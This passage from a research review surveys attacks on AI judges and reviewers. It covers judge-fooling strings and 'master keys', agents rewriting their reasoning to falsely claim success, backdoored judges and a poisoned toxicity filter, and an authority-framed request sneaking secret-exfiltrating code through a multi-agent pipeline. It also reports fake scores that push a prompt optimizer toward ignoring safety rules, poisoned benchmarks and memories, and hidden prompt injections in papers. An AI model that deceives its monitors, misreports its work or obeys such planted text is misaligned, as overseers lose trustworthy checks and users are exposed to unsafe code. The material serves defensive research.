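An attacker can fool a judge without having access to it. Strings optimised on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, also worked in 88% of attempts on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4. Three detection methods missed between 40% and 100% of the attacks. But all these models are at least two years old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

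A much simpler attack uses "master keys", which are nearly empty answers such as a single punctuation mark or a stock phrase that introduces a line of reasoning and then stops. Judges that compare answers with a known solution, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, accepted some of them as correct in up to 80% of cases. Al Masoud and colleagues report that this happens because judges tend to solve the problem instead of assessing the answer, and that larger models have a stronger tendency to do so. A list of banned phrases wouldn't help much, because researchers were able to find new keys automatically. Training a judge on such openings labelled as wrong brought false acceptances close to zero.

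In another study that the review covers, adding a phrase of as few as four words made several judges that scored one text at a time give top marks to any text. Judges that compared two texts were harder to fool this way, because a phrase that helps one text can equally help the other. Attacks also worked better on tasks such as translation than on mathematics and logic, where good wording does less to make up for a wrong answer.

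Alibaba's PAI-Judge, a commercial judge with its own defences, was also vulnerable. Ordinary attacks on it failed, but optimised text followed by a long irrelevant passage raised its average sub-scores from about 1.5 to over 6.

### Persuasive claims about the work

A judge often sees an agent's explanation of its work as well as the work itself. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether a false explanation alone could change the verdict. The researchers collected 800 records of agents doing tasks on websites, such as booking a room or finding a product. Each record has the form

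T = ((o₁, c₁, a₁), …, (o_K, c_K, a_K))

where o is what the agent saw at a given step, usually a screenshot, c is the reasoning it wrote and a is the action it took. A language model then rewrote every c and left every o and a unchanged. Any systematic change in the verdict must therefore come from the rewritten reasoning.

In one task, the agent had to book a hot-spring stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected the error and marked the run as a failure. The reasoning was then rewritten to say that the agent had selected 30 March and that the site had confirmed it. The judge now marked the run as a success, although the record still showed the click on 31 March.

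The main measure is the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that the judge marks as successful. The abstract reports that manipulation raised this rate by "up to 90%", which is a relative increase and not 90 percentage points. When the rewritten reasoning invented progress, GPT-4o's false positive rate rose by 27.3 points, or 93.8% of its original value. The original rate must therefore have been

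27.3 / 0.938 ≈ 29.1%

and the new rate about 56.4%. GPT-4o thus went from passing about 29 of every 100 failed runs to passing about 56.

Percentage points measure the damage better than relative increases. The false positive rate of o4-mini rose by 117%, a larger relative increase than GPT-4o's, but only by 7.5 points because it started at about 6%. Claims of invented progress typically worsened the most vulnerable judges' results by 20 to 30 points. Making the reasoning sound more confident, without adding false claims, worsened them by 5 to 10 points.

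When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points, so trouble reading the images doesn't explain the result. The judges often accepted the agent's account without comparing it with the agent's actions.

Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. But when judges were strongly warned, or weren't shown the reasoning at all, the share of successful runs they recognised fell by 10 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that these measures mostly make judges stricter, and don't help them tell real progress from fake.

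Rewriting finished records is an artificial test, because an agent told to mislead might also act differently. In a smaller test, the researchers ran two live agents on 50 tasks and told one to describe every problem as minor. The agents succeeded about equally often, but the judges overestimated the success rate of the one told to play down problems by 19.6 points in one case and 22.9 in the other.

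An author can influence a critic without making any false claim. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded the abstracts of scientific papers without changing the science. The strongest version of the attack succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original AI review had recommended rejection. It raised ratings on a 10-point scale by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Rewriting took about five minutes and cost about a dollar for a ten-page paper. It looks much like ordinary editing, so a journal would struggle to forbid it.

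### Poisoned training data

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns in training and follows only when a particular trigger appears. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) put backdoors into judges that rate answers from 1 to 5. They added a trigger to some of the judges' training examples and gave those examples the top score. They also trained the adversary's model to include the trigger in every answer. The judges then gave those answers high scores regardless of their quality.

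How well this works depends on what the adversary can change in the training data. The table shows results for a trigger that was a rare string of letters and appeared in 10% of the training examples.

| What the adversary can choose | Example | Average score before and after | Answers given the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text of the examples | Publishing pages that a developer later collects | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.25% |
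| The text and its scores | A dishonest annotator | 1.35 → 2.96 | 25.0% |
| The text, its scores and which examples to poison | Publishing a poisoned model for others to download | 1.51 → 4.90 | 93.8% |

An adversary with the most access needed much less poisoned data. When only 1% of the examples contained the trigger, the average score rose from 1.4 to 4.6. The evidence that the weakest adversary can succeed is limited. Its score rose when the trigger was the rare string but fell slightly when the trigger was a writing style or a sentence structure, either of which would be harder to notice.

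Tong and colleagues also poisoned a toxicity judge, a model that screens out harmful prompts. With 10% of the data poisoned, the judge passed toxic prompts 89% of the time, according to the abstract. In the detailed results, the rate is 82.87%, up from 45.03% before the poisoning, an increase of about 38 points. The judge's accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 92.7%, so a routine test would not have revealed the backdoor.

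Their remedy is model merging, which averages the parameters of two models trained from the same starting point:

θ_merged = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

One repair merged a judge that scores single answers with one that compares pairs, weighting them equally (α = 0.5). Both judges had backdoors, but averaging them seems to dilute the link between the trigger and the score. The share of answers with the top score fell from 93.8% to zero, and the average score fell from 4.90 to 1.62. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers rose from 45.0% to 53.8%, so the repair didn't make the judge worse.

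Merging didn't help in every case. It left the modest score increase from web poisoning almost unchanged (2.38 compared with 2.33), and Tong and colleagues give no merging result for the toxicity judge. Merging also requires access to the parameters of two suitable models, which a company that rents its critic from an AI provider doesn't have.

An adversary can also bias a judge by editing its rubric, the written criteria it applies. Al Masoud and colleagues count this among training-time attacks, though it changes C in their formula, not θ. In the study they describe, small edits to a rubric lowered a judge's accuracy by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness, though the judge still did well on the standard tests. Independent evaluators rated the biased rubrics higher than the originals, so reading a rubric carefully may not reveal the problem.

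### Reviewers in a software pipeline

Most of the experiments above involve a single judge, but a software pipeline usually has several checks. Sidot (2026), in *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, tested whether such checks would stop a malicious request from outside. The test pipeline has five agents, each running on a different model. A triage agent reads incoming requests, a developer writes the code, a security scanner and a reviewer check it, and an approver deploys it.

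The adversary can only submit one request. It asks for a feature that collects usage data, but the code would send all of the program's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys, to an outside server. The crude version of the request only asks for the feature, while the authority-framed version adds that the security team has already approved it and that nobody needs to review it again. By the time the scanner sees the code, it comes from the pipeline's own developer and contains nothing that looks technically suspicious. An automatic detector of dangerous code flagged none of 40 authority-framed runs.

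In the worst case, with authority framing and no scanner, the pipeline deployed the malicious code in 11 of 20 runs. This 55% rate is the headline result, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. When the scanner was present, the malicious code got through in 4 of 40 runs with authority framing and 2 of 40 without it.

The scanner's decisions are better evidence that the fake approval mattered. It blocked about 20% of the authority-framed changes, compared with 35% (42 of 119) of the crude ones. Chance could explain this gap, but some agents also cited the fake approval as their reason for accepting code after correctly describing what it did.

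The scanner seems to have protected the pipeline in ways besides blocking attacks. Without it, authority-framed attacks succeeded in 35% to 55% of runs, and blocking a fifth of them wouldn't lower that to 10%. Sidot reports that the developer sometimes removed the secrets from the code after a warning, which may explain part of the difference.

Sidot also tested whether agents check less carefully when they expect others to check too, as people sometimes do. Half of the critics were told in their instructions that they were the only security check, and the other half that they were one of several. Faced with the crude request, the scanner blocked 41% of changes when told it was the only check and 30% when told it was one of several. The reviewer and approver showed smaller gaps in the same direction. But the scanner's gap could be due to chance, since a gap at least that large would appear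 about a quarter of the time if the instruction had no effect (p = 0.25). The malicious code got through equally often in both groups, in 4 of 60 runs.

Instructing the scanner to explain what it had checked made more difference. It then blocked 44% of changes instead of 20%, though only in the group that thought it was the sole check. The study used one scenario and one assignment of models to roles, and it comes from Senthex, the company whose security product recorded the runs.

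The adversary in that pipeline gets one message, but an adversary that wrote the code under review can also answer the reviewer's objections. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in a code-review experiment. The author agent submits software with a subtle flaw that passes the standard tests. In one scenario, the codes that keep users logged in are too predictable. In the other, rounding errors make some invoices wrong by a cent. The reviewer has a written policy and can run a security test that exposes the flaw. The two agents exchange up to eight messages, and the author is instructed to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion.

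Smith and colleagues combined the results with those of two similar experiments, in which agents reviewed a company's privacy compliance and a scientific report. Instructing the author agent to deceive raised approval rates by 31.2 percentage points, to persuade by 18.9, and to coerce by 5.7. Persuasion had its largest effect in code review. Part of each increase may come from extra attempts, because the manipulative author could try again after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

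Persuasion and deception were also hard to separate. The authors made false claims in 57% of the persuasion runs, even though their instructions forbade it. In the deception runs of the code-review experiment, however, false claims made little difference. The reviewer approved the code in 48% of runs with a false claim and 44% of runs without one. Most approvals without a false claim rested partly on statements that the author couldn't have known to be true, for example about which traffic would reach the software. Nothing in the files confirmed or contradicted these statements, so the researchers didn't count them as false, but the reviewer repeated them as facts.

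The reviewers handled open threats better. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time, and they never gave a threat as the reason for approving a request. A critic that resists pressure may therefore still accept an unsupported claim.

An adversary may not need to address the reviewer. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studied an attacker who splits a vulnerability into three routine work requests for a coding agent. One task might add a field to user profiles, the next might let users edit it, and the last might fix a bug that stops the edits from being saved. The tasks create the vulnerability only in combination. Nine coding agents produced exploitable code in 53.3% to 85.9% of 199 such sequences. The researchers confirmed this by running an attack on each finished application, so the result doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

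They then asked reviewing agents to assess the combined changes. Ten reviewer configurations approved an average of 24.8% of the vulnerable changes when they saw only the changes, and 16.4% when they could also search the rest of the code. The researchers also tried a different prompt on five reviewers, including a small open model that was not among the ten. It told them to think like a penetration tester, someone whose job is to break into systems, and to name a specific type of weakness whenever they rejected a change.

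| Reviewer | Approved, changes only | Approved, with all the code | Approved, penetration-tester prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.3 | 24.6% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.6% | 13.1% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.8% | 70.9% | 11.6% |

The new prompt helped all five reviewers, though GPT-5.4 did better with access to all the code. Gemma, the small model, did worse when it had more code to read.

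The test favors the new prompt because Steinberg and Gal selected the attacks using reviewers with an ordinary prompt, and no attacker tried to adapt to the new one. A suspicious reviewer may also reject more good code, just as the judges in *Gaming the Judge* rejected more successful runs. The only measurement of this effect is for Gemma, which rejected 4.6% of 608 real code changes under the new prompt.

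### Attempts outside the laboratory

People have already tried to manipulate AI critics in scientific publishing, recruitment and the courts, but the evidence that they succeeded is much weaker.

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in draft papers by researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. Zhicheng Lin later identified 18 such manuscripts, and Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações* reports that Nature confirmed at least 18. One author claimed that the instructions were a trap for reviewers who secretly used AI, but Lin rejected this explanation because a trap wouldn't need to ask for praise.

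Hidden prompts have also reached published papers, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports. The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper after readers noticed instructions to AI reviewers in its data availability statement. According to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the authors confirmed that they had put a hidden prompt in the revised manuscript. The retraction notice cites a breach of editorial policy and doesn't claim that the prompt influenced a review, so the paper could have been accepted on human reviews alone.

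The other cases also lack evidence that the manipulation worked. A study of 196,682 résumés found hidden prompts in about 1% of them, but this figure doesn't show whether the prompts got any applicant an interview. In July 2026, a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion containing tiny white text that told AI models to agree with him. The court sanctioned him, so the confirmed harm was to him. According to the headline in Techdirt's *prompt injection* archive, he responded by hiding more text.

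The best evidence that hidden text changes real reviews comes from conference organisers who used it. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes how two machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers. The NeurIPS instructions told any AI model reading the paper to use certain telltale phrases in its review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, said it identified hundreds of reviewers misusing AI. The hidden text must therefore have reached these reviewers' models and altered what they wrote. But it altered only the wording, and a model that inserts a harmless phrase might still refuse to recommend a bad paper.

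## What happens when a system learns from manipulated scores?

If a system uses scores to rewrite its own instructions, a manipulated score can affect its work long after the conversation it came from, as in the example of the rating service that marks down the old date library.

### How an optimizer turns scores into instructions

Zhao and colleagues ran most of their tests with TextGrad, an optimizer that Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and Boen (2024) presented in *TextGrad*. Its design imitates the training of a neural network, in which software calculates how each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts it. TextGrad replaces the calculation with written advice from a language model. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) writes the update as

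P′ = M(P, ∇L)

Here P is the current system prompt and P′ is the new one. L is the assessment of an answer, which can be as simple as a note that the answer was wrong. ∇L, a symbol borrowed from calculus, is the written advice on how to change the prompt, and M is the language model that rewrites the prompt.

The optimizer applies this update after each scored batch, and the next batch runs on the new prompt.

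P′ contains what the optimizer learned from the scores, but not the scores themselves. In the date-library case, anyone reading the coder's new prompt would see a reasonable-looking preference for one package, with no sign that it came from false scores.

### Hijacked and forged scores

The harmful requests in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues came from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing whether models refuse. They used 100 requests for optimization and kept 300 for testing. GPT-4.1 both answered the requests and rewrote the prompt. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of test requests that received a harmful answer. Their main measure was its highest value at any step minus its initial value:

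ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR₅₀) − ASR₀

| Queries | Scores | Initial ASR | Highest ASR | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% | −0.02 |
| Harmful | Correctness | 8% | 27% | +0.18 |
| Harmful | Harmfulness (hijacked) | 7% | 54% | +0.48 |
| Harmful, with fake scores in the text | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% | +0.23 |
| Harmful, with fake scores in the text | Correctness | 8% | 56% | +0.48 |
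| 10% harmful with fake scores, 90% mostly harmless | Helpfulness | 8% | 18% | +0.10 |

(Some differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

Harmful queries alone did not make the system less safe. Because the measure uses the highest rate, a value of −0.02 means the system was safer after each of the 50 steps than at the start. The optimizer's instructions mentioned only helpfulness, but after the first batch of harmful requests, the optimizer told the model to put safety first.

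The researchers hijacked the score by replacing the helpfulness ratings with ratings of how harmful each answer was, while still instructing the optimizer to improve helpfulness. The highest attack success rate was 54%, with a prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. Trace, a second optimizer that works quite differently, gave a similar result (+0.45). The false scores didn't obviously contradict the optimizer's instructions, since complying with a harmful request can look like being helpful. Scores that rewarded plainly useless answers might have been less convincing.

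The fake-score attack requires no access to the scorer. The attacker adds a fake rating to the text of each query, high if the request is likely to get a harmful answer and low if it isn't. The attacker can find out which requests get harmful answers by trying them on the public system. The genuine scores arrive unaltered, so an inspection of the scoring service would find nothing wrong. The attack works because the optimizer treats part of the query as feedback on it. Marking the boundaries of each query reduced ΔASR from 0.23 to 0.07.

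The result for 10% poisoned data is harder to interpret because the queries changed along with the scores. The increase from −0.02 to +0.10 is measured against a run with only harmful queries, and those queries had led the optimizer to make the system safer. A mostly harmless set is less likely to have that effect. The study reports no run with the same mixture of queries and no fake scores, so some of the increase may have come from the change in queries.

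### A worst case, and a badly chosen score

Zhao and colleagues chose the highest rate because there is no standard number of steps, and an operator might stop at the worst moment. The measure is therefore a worst case, not the harm to expect from a typical prompt. Even if the rate only fluctuated randomly around its initial value, the highest of 50 readings would tend to exceed that value. This could explain part of a small increase, but hardly one of 48 percentage points.

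The highest rate also doesn't show how long the danger lasted. The attack success rate didn't climb steadily with fake scores and helpfulness ratings. It rose in 44% of steps, compared with 49% in the run with harmful queries alone. The researchers report no margins of error, although they describe the optimization process as random.

The correctness scores were genuine but still raised the measure by 0.18. A third scorer, also meant to measure helpfulness separately from safety, raised it by 0.16. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their default helpfulness score partly reflects harmlessness, so it rewards safe answers as well as useful ones. A correct answer to a dangerous question can score well on correctness alone. An operator can therefore make a system less safe just by choosing a score that leaves out safety, although all the queries in these runs were still harmful.

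A poor choice of score also helps an attacker. When the researchers combined correctness ratings with fake scores, attacks succeeded up to 56% of the time, slightly above the 54% they reached by controlling the score itself.

### Why a number is harder to inspect than a critique

If a reviewer calls the date library unsafe, the coder can look up whether that is true. A score of 3 out of 10 gives the coder no claim to look up, and it doesn't show whether it measures security, harmfulness or the scorer's commercial interests. To check the score, the operator has to score the same answers again or compare several independent scorers, which Zhao and colleagues suggest as a defence.

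Individual scores may also look reasonable even when the pattern across them is biased. If the rating service gives a 6 to patches that use the old library and an 8 to comparable patches that use the new package, an engineer could defend any one of these scores. The bias shows only across many patches, and the optimizer is designed to find and use such patterns.

The score the system is supposed to improve may be a weak warning sign. In the fake-score attack, the average helpfulness score was 0.57, or 0.60 when only 10% of the data was poisoned, compared with 0.61 in the run with harmful queries alone. The comparison is rough because the two sets of queries differ, but an operator watching the average would probably have noticed nothing.

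### The precedent in model training

The same problem arose earlier in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer and its ratings then guide the language model's training. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) reversed the choices in some conversations and added a secret word to them. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the word was present. But about 5% of the data had to be poisoned before the finished language model reliably gave harmful answers to prompts with the word, so the language model's training removed much of the effect of smaller attacks.

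*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can manipulate what a model learns with only an ordinary user's access to upvotes and downvotes. The attacker asks the model to choose randomly between two statements and upvotes the false one. When 10% of 2,000 training examples were poisoned, a small model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of two-option questions, compared with 5% before. It still gave its original answer to open-ended questions about the animal. The attack affected open-ended answers more when it promoted insecure code, which appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers.

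These attacks change a model's weights, which people can't simply read. A prompt optimizer changes a prompt written in plain text, so the result is easier to inspect and undo if the operator recognises it as a problem.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Some experimental coding agents use test scores to improve their own instructions and tools. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tested whether an adversary could corrupt such agents by supplying only the benchmark, the set of tasks the agents use to measure their performance.

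In the main benchmark, the agent had to write programs that download data over HTTPS. A program normally checks the server's certificate, which proves that it has reached the real site. The test servers presented certificates that would fail any normal check, so the agent could pass only by turning the check off. The scores were accurate, since a passing program did download the data. The manipulation was in the choice of tasks, which rewarded a practice that is sometimes acceptable on a private test server but dangerous on the public internet.

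After evolving on this benchmark, each agent solved ten ordinary tasks three times, all involving public sites with valid certificates. A system called Hyperagents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, turned the check off in all 30 solutions after each of two evolutions. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) did the same after each of three evolutions, two on Qwen3.5 and one on Sonnet 4.5. Agents that evolved on a version of the benchmark with valid certificates never turned the check off.

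SICA has a committee of three language-model reviewers that examines each proposed change, but it did not stop the harmful instruction. In the Qwen runs, all three reviewers endorsed turning off the check in every case, and their objections concerned complexity and testing. In the Sonnet run, the agent proposing the changes recognised the instruction as bad security practice and suggested restricting it. The committee asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction remained unrestricted.

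Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent from each system and let it continue evolving on a different benchmark. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions to the ordinary tasks still had the flaw. The third system is their modified version of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM).

| Later benchmark | Modified DGM | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
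| The version with valid certificates | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark built to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Honest scores on the version with valid certificates didn't repair the agents, because a program that skips the certificate check still works on a site with a valid certificate and passes the test. The general security benchmark also had little effect, because the description of its relevant task didn't mention HTTPS and the agent often wrote safe code for it. Only a benchmark built with knowledge of the attack had much effect, and even then Hyperagents was the only system to delete the harmful instruction entirely.

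The attack has clear limits. The original DGM includes an instruction to avoid improvements specific to one benchmark, and it produced none of the tools the attack requires until the researchers changed that instruction. Even the modified version wrote safe code when it ran on Sonnet 4.5. Several other planted flaws looked unpromising in early tests, and an attempt to plant a secret backdoor mostly failed. Every task in the successful benchmark encouraged the flaw, so it's unclear whether a few poisoned tasks in a large benchmark would be enough.

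### Lessons stored in memory

Many agents learn by saving lessons and records of past tasks instead of rewriting their prompts. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attacked agents that distil such records into general rules. The attacker is an ordinary user who submits unusual problems with solutions that are correct for those problems but wrong for most others. Each solution comes with a warning that using a different method would be disastrous. In the date-library case, a user might describe an obscure calendar that the old library does mishandle, and warn that the mistake could wipe out a company's payroll. The coder might then save a rule never to use that library.

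With normal memory, a GPT-4o agent answered 91.4% of school mathematics problems correctly. After the attack it answered 40.3% correctly, below the 82.6% it achieved with no memory. GPT-5.4, running in the agent product OpenClaw, fell from 98.9% to 28.6% on mathematics and from 93.1% to 69.4% on medical questions.

Most of the attack's success came from the warnings. On mathematics, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 59.1% of cases with the warning and 14.6% without it. It still succeeded in 40.3% of cases when a language model screened the inputs and memories for false or harmful content, because the solutions were correct. In a test on the use of software tools, the rule was still effective after 50 harmless queries, with a success rate of 72%. However, the attack was weak when only a small share of the cases in a batch came from the attacker. An agent that learns from many users at once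 would therefore be less vulnerable, unless the attacker could supply a large share of the batch.

A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a real attack. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that correctly identifies an attack but learns too broad a rule from it, and then refuses legitimate actions.

An adversary can also plant records of supposedly successful work. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) used a document containing code that, when the agent ran it, built a memory store of 110 records. Ten of them recommended unsafe shortcuts such as skipping validation. These ten made up 9% of the store but 47.9% of retrievals (23 of 48) across 12 ordinary queries. The experiment measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have taken the shortcuts. The researchers also wrote every record in the store, and an agent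 with thousands of its own might retrieve the planted ones less often.

A larger test in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) did measure attack success, which averaged 50.5% across two agents.

In *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, the deciding agent receives only the finished memory, not the experiences behind it. Some of the attacks change only which experiences the memory keeps or the order in which it absorbs them, so the memory can mislead even if every record behind it is true. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may retrieve an entry weeks after it was written, so a detector that examines one exchange at a time can't connect the harm to its cause.

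Manipulation can also spread through memory that agents share. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) studies poisoned memories that look like lessons from past successes and that agents retrieve and reuse in later rounds. If the coder and the reviewer share a memory, a false lesson about the date library could lead the coder to replace it and the reviewer to approve the replacement.

The completed patch might then enter the store as a new success. *MemoryDojo* (2026) therefore measures how often an agent retrieves the original poisoned entry separately from how often it retrieves later entries that carry the same content. Deleting the first false lesson about the library would leave the later ones in place, and they would be records of work the agents really did.

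## Can an agent check feedback before acting on it?

Checking feedback involves a trade-off. An agent that ignores all criticism makes no false reversals, but it also leaves every real mistake in place. Balanced accuracy gives these two kinds of error equal weight, although one may cost far more than the other. Bui therefore also defines an expected loss:

loss = (c_break × false reversal rate + c_miss × (1 − correction rate)) / 2

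Here c_break is the cost of breaking work that was right, and c_miss is the cost of leaving a real defect unrepaired.

The coder in the date-library example abandoned 45% of its correct fixes and repaired 80% of its real bugs. Suppose a more stubborn coder abandons 10% of its correct fixes but repairs only 40% of its real bugs.

| Cost of each error | Loss, original coder | Loss, stubborn coder |
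|---|---|---|
| Breaking 1, missing 1 | (0.45 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.325 | (0.10 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.35 |
| Breaking 3, missing 1 | (1.35 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.775 | (0.30 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.45 |

The original coder is slightly better when a broken fix and a missed bug count equally, and clearly worse when a broken fix counts three times as much.

The formula assumes that half of all complaints are mistaken. If the share is q, the loss becomes

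loss = q × c_break × false reversal rate + (1 − q) × c_miss × (1 − correction rate)

When both kinds of error count equally and 90% of complaints are mistaken, the original coder's loss is 0.425 and the stubborn coder's is 0.15. An adversary who controls the reviewer also controls q, the share of complaints that are mistaken. If a malicious reviewer objects only to correct work, q is 1 and the best policy is to ignore the reviewer completely. But the coder isn't given q, so it needs a way to distinguish good complaints from bad ones.

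### Recording the evidence before the criticism arrives

Bui's method, Thinking-in-Bets, has the agent write a private checklist before it reads any criticism. The agent lists the main claims the work depends on, and for each one gives its confidence from 0 to 1 and its evidence, such as a passing test, or notes that the claim is a guess. It also lists the approaches it has already ruled out. When criticism arrives, the agent works out which claims the criticism concerns and leaves the others alone.

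| Confidence in the claim | Vague criticism | Specific criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the alleged fault and revise only if it is real |
| Below 0.5 | Ask a question before editing, if several claims could be at fault | Fix that claim and keep the rest |

Bui tested the method on five Gemini models and eight benchmarks covering software, professional reports, finance, academic questions and command-line work. In one test, the models judged whether a code patch met its requirements, and a simulated user then complained without naming a failing case. Ordinary agents reversed 12.2% of their correct judgements (744 of 6,074), while agents with a checklist reversed 1 of 6,130.

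The checklist protected sound drafts much better when agents wrote it before reading the criticism. In the test on professional reports and calculations, ordinary agents spoiled 41 of 75 sound drafts. Agents that wrote the checklist beforehand spoiled 9, and agents that wrote the same checklist after reading the criticism spoiled 34. The early checklist hardly reduced successful corrections, which fell from 24 to 23 out of 25.

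In some tests, Bui achieved a large part of the improvement just by instructing the agent to stand firm unless the criticism contained new evidence. On 476 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where half the hints were valid and half were mistaken, balanced accuracy on four models ranged from 56.9% to 71.6% for ordinary agents, 62.2% to 78.8% with the instruction alone, and 63.0% to 79.0% with the full method.

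On unfinished code, agents that followed the instruction left their code unchanged after 6 of 11 valid bug reports, while agents with a checklist edited their code after all 11. Ordinary agents also responded to every valid report, so the checklist only avoided a problem the instruction had created.

The method's results were weakest when mistaken complaints and valid bug reports arrived together during a coding session. The table combines four models. In the On-Demand version, the agent writes a checklist only when its overall confidence is below 0.9.

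| Method | False reversals | Successful corrections | Balanced accuracy | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 12.8% | 55.6% | 0.714 | 43.8% |
| Checklist before every reply | 12.1% | 39.1% | 0.635 | 27.5% |
| On-Demand | 11.1% | 46.2% | 0.675 | 36.2% |

Under the loss formula, On-Demand would beat the ordinary agent only if breaking working code counted nearly six times as much as missing a bug. Bui emphasises the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, where On-Demand raised balanced accuracy from 0.735 to 0.837. Among the other three models, balanced accuracy rose slightly for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 0.750 to 0.771, but fell from 0.624 to 0.614 for 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 0.688 to 0.464 for 3.6 Flash.

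A checklist can make an agent stick with a bad first answer. On a set of financial questions, the smaller models often started with a wrong calculation, and most of the replies contained a useful hint. Writing a checklist before every reply lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's pass rate from 74% to 42%. Gemini 4.0 Argon, whose first answers were better, fell only from 86% to 84%. On SycEval, the set of open-ended questions, the checklist roughly halved false reversals but lowered balanced accuracy for four of the five models.

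These tests also leave out the critic most dangerous to a pipeline, a dishonest reviewer who can make specific criticisms. The complaints in the tests came from simulated users and were usually brief objections without evidence. In the date-library case, the coder's checklist might include a well-tested claim that the library handles dates correctly and an untested guess that it is secure. If the reviewer criticizes the guess in specific terms, the coder should fix it under the method's rule for weak claims and specific criticism. The checklist therefore protects only the claims the agent has checked.

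A critic who keeps complaining can also influence the agent's checklist. In one coding session that Bui describes, the agent had met all six of its goals and left its work unchanged after a generic complaint. But in its next checklist, the agent cited that complaint as evidence that the work needed revision. After another complaint, it rewrote the module, which then no longer met five of the six goals.

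### What each kind of check can establish

An agent that does decide to investigate a complaint has several ways to do so, and they answer different questions.

| Check | What it can establish | If the critic cites real but misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical instruction | Nothing about the claim; it only makes the agent harder to persuade | Likely to fail, because the critic does have evidence |
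| Checking the cited source | That the source exists and contains the claim | Fails, unless the agent also checks that the source applies |
| Running tests | That the work does what the tests require | Works only if a test covers the disputed point |
| Searching for counterevidence | That other sources contradict the claim or limit it | Can work, if the evidence exists and the agent finds it |
| Tracing provenance | Where the claim came from and whether its supporters are independent | Fails if the original source is genuine and reputable |

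Suppose the reviewer cites a genuine security notice about the date library, but the notice concerns an old version that the project doesn't use. The coder opens the link and finds what the reviewer described. The notice comes from a respected database, so checking its source only makes it more credible. The date tests pass with either package, but they don't check for security problems. To reject the complaint, the coder has to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, by comparing the affected versions with the one the project uses.

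Real pages about the wrong subject can harm a model's answers almost as much as obviously irrelevant ones. In the HotpotQA tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored less than half as high with genuine paragraphs from related pages as it did with no evidence.

When Zhang and colleagues warned their agents that tool feedback might be unreliable, the improvement was small compared with the damage from persistently misleading results. Qwen was more likely to fail when it used more hedging language after its first search, so a model can sound uncertain about bad evidence and still follow it.

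Repeating a query is another easy check. It exposes a tool that gives erratic answers, but not one that is consistently wrong. The corrupted calculator in the same study always returned the same wrong value for a given sum, so asking it again would only have seemed to confirm the error. A dishonest reviewer can likewise repeat its false claim each time the coder asks.

Counterevidence is more useful because it can come from a source the critic doesn't control. But the agents in the loan study by Zang and colleagues often failed to retrieve it on their own, so it might be better for a pipeline to require certain lookups. For example, the coder could be required to query a vulnerability database for the exact library version before acting on any security complaint.

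### Rejecting bad feedback is only half the job

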